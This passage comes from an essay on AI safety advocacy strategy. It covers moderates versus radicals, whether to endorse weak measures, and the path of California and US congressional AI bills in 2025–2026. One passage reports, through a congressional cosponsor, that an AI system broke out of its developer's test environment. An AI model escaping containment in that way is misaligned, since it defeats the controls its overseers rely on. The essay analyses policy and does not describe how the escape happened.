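The six-week delay to pretraining would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. He thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. All these figures are medians from very wide distributions. The estimate for the longest waiting period generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

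Lifland thinks the world needs many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and said little about international agreement.

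Lifland saw some value in an offer of two months, which someone who wants years could easily dismiss as worthless. Part of his reason was that a company that tries a 14-day wait gets practice at pacing itself. This stepping-stone argument is plausible here because a regulator could lengthen a waiting period without a new law, much as Germany could raise a percentage.

Lifland's reply is also an unusually good example of endorsing a measure while calling it inadequate. He told his readers how far it fell short, just as the experimenters told participants how little the green energy nudge would do. But few people read technical blogs, and a senator's staff would probably remember that he had supported the plan.

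### Working as a moderate

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about what kind of work to do, and this affects what they are willing to endorse. They are also part of a larger debate. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) describes that debate as a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, calls himself a moderate. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he uses the word for people who look for measures that AI companies could easily adopt and try to get the companies to spend a little more on safety. Radicals seek much more demanding restrictions on AI development, as PauseAI and MIRI do. He argues that moderate work keeps a person better informed. He speaks to company staff who know the subject and notice when he is bluffing, so he has to make arguments he can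 defend, and he expects to change his own mind sometimes. Campaigners speak mostly to people who know little about AI and have little time, so they are under more pressure to be catchy than careful.

Moderates also make specific requests, so they can see whether anyone acts on them. Campaigners often can't tell whether anyone is acting on their demands, and Shlegeris thinks this makes it easier for people who only claim to be on their side to mislead them, though he admits this has happened to moderates too.

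He concedes that moderates can become too friendly toward the companies, and he thinks working inside one also carries substantial risks. He is enthusiastic about many radical projects and might join one someday. He also doesn't think that being well informed proves the moderates' strategy right. They may be better informed partly because they choose easier questions. It's much easier to learn whether a company will pay for a new monitoring tool than whether the world would agree to a treaty.

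Yudkowsky replied in the comments that moderates believe what sounds reasonable to the people around them. His examples were two reports from the circle around Open Philanthropy, one with a median date of about 2050 for human-level AI and another that put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Other commenters showed that he had misdescribed the second report, and he accepted the correction. He may still be right that wanting to seem sensible distorted people's forecasts. But Shlegeris had defended only moderate strategies, which, as another commenter pointed out, are different from moderate beliefs. For example, someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can still try to persuade a company to log what its models do.

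The best evidence for asking directly comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns in Britain for binding rules on the most powerful AI. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign, which talks openly about extinction and superintelligence. Some people had advised the group to stick to current problems. Supporting a campaign is much easier for a lawmaker than voting for a law over a company's objections, so the 112 supporters can't all be counted as votes for such a law. Their support does suggest that the weak results for messages about extinction in message tests may not apply to legislators who sit through a whole briefing.

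### The cost of too much caution

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who is known for surveying AI researchers, disagrees with the many people in AI policy who worry about regulating too much. She argues that the harm from too much regulation is tiny next to the harm from too little. She thinks badly designed rules would mostly slow AI down by accident, which she doesn't consider much of a loss. She also doubts that a stop would last forever, and compares people who fear this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again.

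This reasoning favors accepting nearly any rule that slows AI even slightly, however clumsy, even though it treats the stronger proposal as much more important than the weaker one. On her view, a safety group should refuse a weak bill only if the bill would make a stop less likely or displace a stronger measure.

Grace is also trying the opposite approach to the July statement. Her draft plan in *Memo* (Grace, 2026) is for a group called Firebell, which people would join by endorsing a blunt declaration that AI is a dire threat and an emergency. Members would then spread that message, perhaps by ringing bells outside AI companies. A single fixed declaration makes it harder for the message to drift, but it will presumably attract fewer chief scientists.

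Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues that people worried about catastrophe should oppose a pause. Part of his case is that lobbyists quote pause campaigns against modest bills. If that is right, moderates need to do more than stay quiet about a pause, because silence lets opponents lump them in with the people demanding one. Research on radical flanks gives him some support, since Simpson and colleagues also expected moderates to benefit from publicly distancing themselves from radicals. But opposing a pause helps to defeat it, which would do serious harm if a pause turns out to be necessary. A moderate could get most of the benefit by saying that a bill should be judged on its own merits and that its backers disagree about a pause.

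The same disagreement came up in the autumn of 2026 over what companies should do. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander separates two plans. The first is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. In the second, which is for a world where the race continues, the companies that take safety seriously get ahead and then use their lead to do safety research at the last possible moment. He wants people to work as hard as they can for the first plan while keeping the second available. He objects to campaigners who say that careful companies must stop alone, and careful employees must quit, whatever their rivals do. He thinks this gives up the second plan while raising the chance of a global pause infinitesimally or not at all.

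In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving replies that Alexander chose the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company would announce that it had stopped making its models more capable, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume training if nobody else followed. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals, and adapt the terms as others joined. Alexander might answer that a company should promise to stop if the others do. Irving thinks that is harder than it sounds, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. If the pause failed and ended on schedule, the company would lose some of its lead but could still carry out the second plan.

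## AI legislation in California and the US Congress

California state senator Scott Wiener tried to make compulsory some of the safety promises that AI companies were making voluntarily. In 2024 the legislature passed his bill SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophes such as an AI-assisted attack that does more than $500 million in damage, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill by Wiener.

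### What SB 1047 lost before the veto

Wiener weakened SB 1047 himself about two weeks before the final votes. Anthropic had told legislators that it would support the bill only if they amended it, and several of the amendments were ones it had requested. Conditional support therefore also works for people who want a weaker law. Afterwards Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill.

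| Provision | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by the attorney general over negligent safety practices | Before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Only if a company breaks the law's reporting rules or its own published commitments |
| New state agency to monitor compliance | Yes | No | No |
| Safety statements under penalty of perjury | Yes | No | No |
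| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against harm | "Reasonable care" | Whatever the company's own framework promises |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bill's main supporters stayed with it, including the advocacy groups Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, said the amendments broke his heart and the law would not be nearly enough, but he still wanted Newsom to sign it. He hoped the mere possibility of a lawsuit would make companies more careful. A law professor had told him that existing law already required reasonable care, but couldn't deter people who didn't know it applied to them. Marcus also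 feared that a defeat would convince people that big technology companies always win, and hurt later bills.

He also saw a risk in success, because legislators might decide they had dealt with AI. Newsom made a similar argument for his veto, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. But he wasn't waiting for a stricter bill, and the bill he signed a year later requires less of companies than the one he vetoed.

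The amendments may have won some votes in the legislature, but they did not persuade the governor to sign the bill. Before weakening a bill to please a critic, a sponsor should find out whether that critic's approval will persuade the person who can block it.

### SB 53 as a stepping stone

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from experts led by computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two colleagues. Wiener then based a bill, SB 53, on the part of their advice least demanding for companies, which was transparency. The bill requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and keep to their published commitments. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, and this time Anthropic endorsed the bill outright. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

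Newsom might have signed a bill like SB 53 even if nobody had ever written SB 1047, because his own experts had recommended transparency. SB 53 therefore may not show that the door-in-the-face technique worked, although Wiener's return with a smaller request resembles it.

SB 53 did help advance other AI laws. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on the most advanced AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois legislature passed its bill in May 2026, before that summer's AI incidents, and went further than California by requiring outside audits. Bullock (2026), who works on AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, adds in *Congress Should Do Something* that the main federal draft of 2026 copied parts of SB 53 almost word for word. He says the state laws were always meant as a foundation for later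 ones.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted a rewrite that was modeled largely on SB 53 and dropped the ban. SB 53 therefore seems to have lowered the standard in New York, which had a stronger bill, while raising it in states that had no bill.

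SB 53 has not forced every company to be open. Bullock says Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a few general paragraphs on risk, which the law allows.

### A state floor as a national ceiling

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by former congressman Brad Carson, called SB 53 a good first step for California, and in November 2025 called it "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. The two judgments are consistent. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could soon build on SB 53. If Congress adopted the same rules and preempted state law, no state could set stricter ones, and Congress can take years to update a law even when its members agree on the change.

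ARI listed what a federal law would need and SB 53 lacks:

- someone to check whether companies keep their commitments;
- minimum standards, since a company could lawfully announce that it does almost nothing about these risks;
- an agency that can update the rules as the technology changes;
- emergency powers, since a company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

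In July 2025, the US Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have replaced those laws with almost nothing. After that defeat, anyone who wanted preemption had to offer something in return.

### The June draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined him. She said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her. On June 4, 2026, they and four colleagues released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to audits by licensed outside organizations. It would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing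 office, $100 million a year and the power to write rules. In exchange, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

Safety groups objected the same day. Carson called the preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI had already begun advertising in Massachusetts to urge Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption clause. Labor unions and consumer advocates also criticized the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

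One problem was that the clause's scope was unclear. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the state laws on advanced models, while Trahan's own office said in a document that it would "federalize" them. Bullock expected courts to read the clause broadly. The Supreme Court had once struck down a state ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots and children might fall if companies could obey it only by training their models differently. Bullock worried more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when AI would be more dangerous.

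Bullock concluded that the draft contained the best federal framework anyone had proposed but would still do more harm than good. In the earlier formula, the weak law had a negative value, so refusing it made sense even if nothing better was likely to follow.

He also criticized people who rejected the draft without considering it. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced public model, Fable 5. If Congress did nothing, he argued, officials would keep improvising like this, with doubtful legal authority and no settled procedure. He also doubted that the states could fill the gap. Illinois law lets AI companies choose and pay their own auditors under vague standards, so auditors will compete to be the least troublesome. Only the federal government has the staff and powers to prevent that. He therefore proposed that the sponsors preempt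 only the state laws that their framework replaced, and he thought most of the AI safety community would then back the bill or stay neutral.

### What seven weeks of objections changed

In late July the same six representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a rewritten version of the draft's main safety provisions. They had narrowed the preemption to outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, so states could still pass laws on other subjects, such as protecting children. The bill also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

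This rewrite is the best evidence in the sequence that refusing to endorse a bill can improve it. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because its preemption clause was too broad, but had said it was ready to work on the text. The sponsors narrowed the clause, and the group then endorsed the bill as the best proposal so far. Rep. Lori Trahan says in her office's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* that she took the group's criticisms seriously and that its feedback was a big reason for the bill's strength. She had an interest in flattering a new ally, but a cosponsor, Scott Peters, also credited civil society groups in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

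The timing also supports this explanation. Another cosponsor, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment "just this week". That incident can help explain her urgency, but not why the sponsors had spent the previous seven weeks narrowing a preemption clause. House Democrats' hostility to the draft is a more serious rival explanation. Trahan needed her own party's votes whatever the safety groups thought, although the groups' objections may have helped turn her colleagues against it.

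The critics also lost a time limit in the rewrite. The June preemption would have ended after three years, while the narrower July version had no end date, which ARI said would restrict the states permanently. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also pointed out that preemption would begin at once, although the new auditing market would take years to set up. In between, the country could have had neither state nor federal audits. Companies would also still be the first to decide whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it.

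Public Knowledge endorsed the July bill. Bullock called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, despite its flaws. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called it a step in the right direction with important issues remaining, and AVERI, which works on AI auditing, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. ARI welcomed the improvements without endorsing or opposing the bill.

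Trahan's office quoted Calvin and AVERI in a press release under a headline claiming that a broad coalition was praising her bill. The release included their criticisms, but a group that praises a bill while listing its faults should still expect the sponsor to count it as a supporter.

### The September terms

In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reports that over the following week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal program to assess AI systems, and Trahan and Obernolte promoted the FRONTIER Act together.

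On September 16, 20 organizations sent the Senate's leaders a letter, which ARI (2026) published, with the "minimum threshold" that a federal framework should meet:

1. The government, not the companies, sets binding and enforceable safety standards.
2. Independent evaluators must test advanced models before companies use them internally or release them.
3. Federal rules are a floor, and states may add to them.

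The signers ranged from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Individuals signed too, including Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Daniel Kokotajlo. Like Soares in 2023, Bourgon signed a text that asked for much less than MIRI wants.

The July FRONTIER Act did not meet the third term, since it barred states from adding rules on three subjects. Yet Public Knowledge, which had endorsed that bill, and Encode, which had praised it, both signed the letter and asked for more once the politics changed. Their decision might make Trahan a little more cautious the next time she rewrites a bill to satisfy a critic, because she had addressed Public Knowledge's central objection and the group then raised its terms. But the letter was addressed to the Senate and didn't name her bill, and the groups had good reason to ask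 for more, citing the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers.

The letter also didn't commit the groups to oppose anything less than what they told senators they expected. Each group could still accept a compromise, and senators could guess that some would.

None of this produced a vote. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut". House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

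### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would have to weigh the harm to the company and its users. Calvin pointed out that the bill did not require the court to weigh the harm of failing to block the model. The bill would preempt much the same state laws as FRONTIER, and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

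It was better than FRONTIER in some respects, including its rules on company security and on AI systems that do AI research. But it never let the Commerce Department set safety standards, so only Congress could have tightened it. A year earlier, ARI had warned about this combination of weak rules that displace state law and can't easily be updated. Hashim feared that passing the bill would forestall stronger regulation.

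Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Critics obtained this promise within days, much faster than they could have changed a bill in Congress. Anthropic presents itself as careful and had that reputation to protect, and it wanted the good opinion of some of the critics. But the promise covered only the wording on preemption. For some of the other complaints, the company pointed to future proposals.

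### Three bills without preemption

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act (Targeted News Service). The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy announced the outline of another bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They published the bill in early December as a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act around the same time.

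*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

| Proposal | State laws on advanced AI | Who checks the models | Power to block a model | Republican sponsors |
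|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Preempted broadly for three years | Licensed auditors | Unclear | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Preempted on three subjects, with no end date | Licensed auditors | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | 3 |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Preempted | Evaluators who certify themselves | Federal court | Not introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Stronger laws survive | Independent organizations | Government | 0 |
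| MONITOR Act | Stronger laws survive | Independent organizations | Government, which must approve each release | 0 |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Stronger laws survive | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | 1 |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the September terms. It would require models to meet government standards, and it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or require human oversight of AI research. The revised FRONTIER Act still contains no binding federal safety standards, so it meets the third of the three terms but not the first.

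### Whether refusal caused the change

Advocates can point to a steady improvement while safety groups objected at every stage. Congress considered preemption in exchange for almost nothing in 2025, for a real framework in June 2026 and for a better one in July, and by December the leading bills had dropped preemption. But the later steps may have had other causes, and the dates help to distinguish between them.

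The summer's incidents and the employees' warnings made Congress take AI more seriously, and they probably explain much of what the new bills require, such as tests before a company uses a model internally. They explain the end of preemption less well, because Trahan and Obernolte were still promoting a bill that overrode state laws on September 15, after the incidents and the first warnings. By November 19, Trahan had a version without Obernolte. Whatever changed her position probably happened, or at least took full effect, in those nine weeks.

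Both the coalition's letter and the elections fall in that period, but the elections offer a simple explanation for the change in the bill. While Republicans ran the House, a bill needed Republican support even to get a vote, and Obernolte wanted preemption in return for his. Once Democrats had won, Trahan no longer needed his support to get a bill to the floor. As in the agenda-setter model, the change of control could have altered the bill even if no outside group had refused anything.

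The other two bills support the same conclusion. Schiff, Jacobs and Beyer were writing new texts, so no group had to make them remove a preemption clause. The prospect of winning the House had also encouraged Democrats to plan ahead. Solender reported in September that Representative Ted Lieu was already asking his party's leaders for a select committee on AI if they won.

The letter could still have mattered by showing what a bill would need to win broad support. Its third term appears in all three bills, but many Democrats had opposed preemption since June, so the new sponsors might have left it out anyway. Stronger evidence would be a sponsor changing a draft after hearing that the groups would otherwise withhold their support. Trahan's office has described such a change for July, but nobody has published a comparable account for November.

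The groups' refusals probably deserve substantial credit for the July rewrite and less for what happened in December. The groups may also have helped indirectly by attacking preemption in public for a year and advertising against it in Trahan's own state, which made it politically risky for a Democrat to support. Once an election gave Democrats the choice, that risk would have made the clause easier to drop.

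### The superintelligence ban

The strongest proposal in Congress was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban superintelligence, pause development, and outlaw systems that show listed warning signs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, discussed it alongside Hawley's bill and one by Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, that would require companies to build an off switch into their systems. Senators expected none of the three to advance.

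If extreme proposals make milder ones look moderate, the ban should have helped the other bills. The three December bills are stricter than anything that came before the ban, but the employees' warnings and the change of majority in the same months could also explain that. No one seems to have polled people on the other bills with and without mentioning the ban. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of AI capabilities look more like the request in *Pacing the Frontier* than like a ban.

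There is just as little evidence of harm. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, but his post targeted industry leaders who had asked for regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. Both men would probably have objected to much milder bills, and Johnson was declining to bring those to a vote. Maloy put her name to the SAFE AI Act two months after the ban appeared, so the ban did not deter every Republican. Obernolte is absent from the revised FRONTIER Act, but a more obvious explanation than the ban is that the new version lacks the preemption he had worked for.

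The ban's sponsors have been open to narrower measures. In November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar named a ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI impose something close to that by regulation. A group that wants the broader ban could therefore support the SAFE AI Act without giving up that goal, especially since the bill leaves states free to go further.

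### What the stronger bills cost

The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors and three Democrats. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not joined the revised bill. Of the three current bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and it has just one. Republican support matters even with Democrats in charge, because a bill still has to get past a Senate filibuster and a possible veto. Preemption was the main thing Republicans and companies stood to gain from a deal. They have less reason to agree to a deal without it, and Republicans could demand that the clause be restored in exchange for their votes.

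None of the bills is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had defended it as imperfect but able to pass that Congress. It didn't pass, but the groups that withheld their support can hardly have been the reason, since Public Knowledge and many others had endorsed or praised it. Johnson refused to act on AI before the elections and Trump saw no need for a law, and even unanimous support from safety groups would probably not have changed either man's position.

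Delay could still do harm. If Congress had passed the July bill by the end of September 2026, the regulator's main rules would have been due by the end of March 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, companies would not have to meet them until December 2028. One of Anthropic's founders has said that AI may be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers under the act would begin almost immediately, which would reduce the risk from delay but not remove it.

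The fallback if Congress passes nothing has since improved. California, New York and Illinois keep their laws, and a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. That would put part of the second of the coalition's terms into practice before Congress votes, though a president can withdraw such a demand far more easily than Congress can repeal a law.
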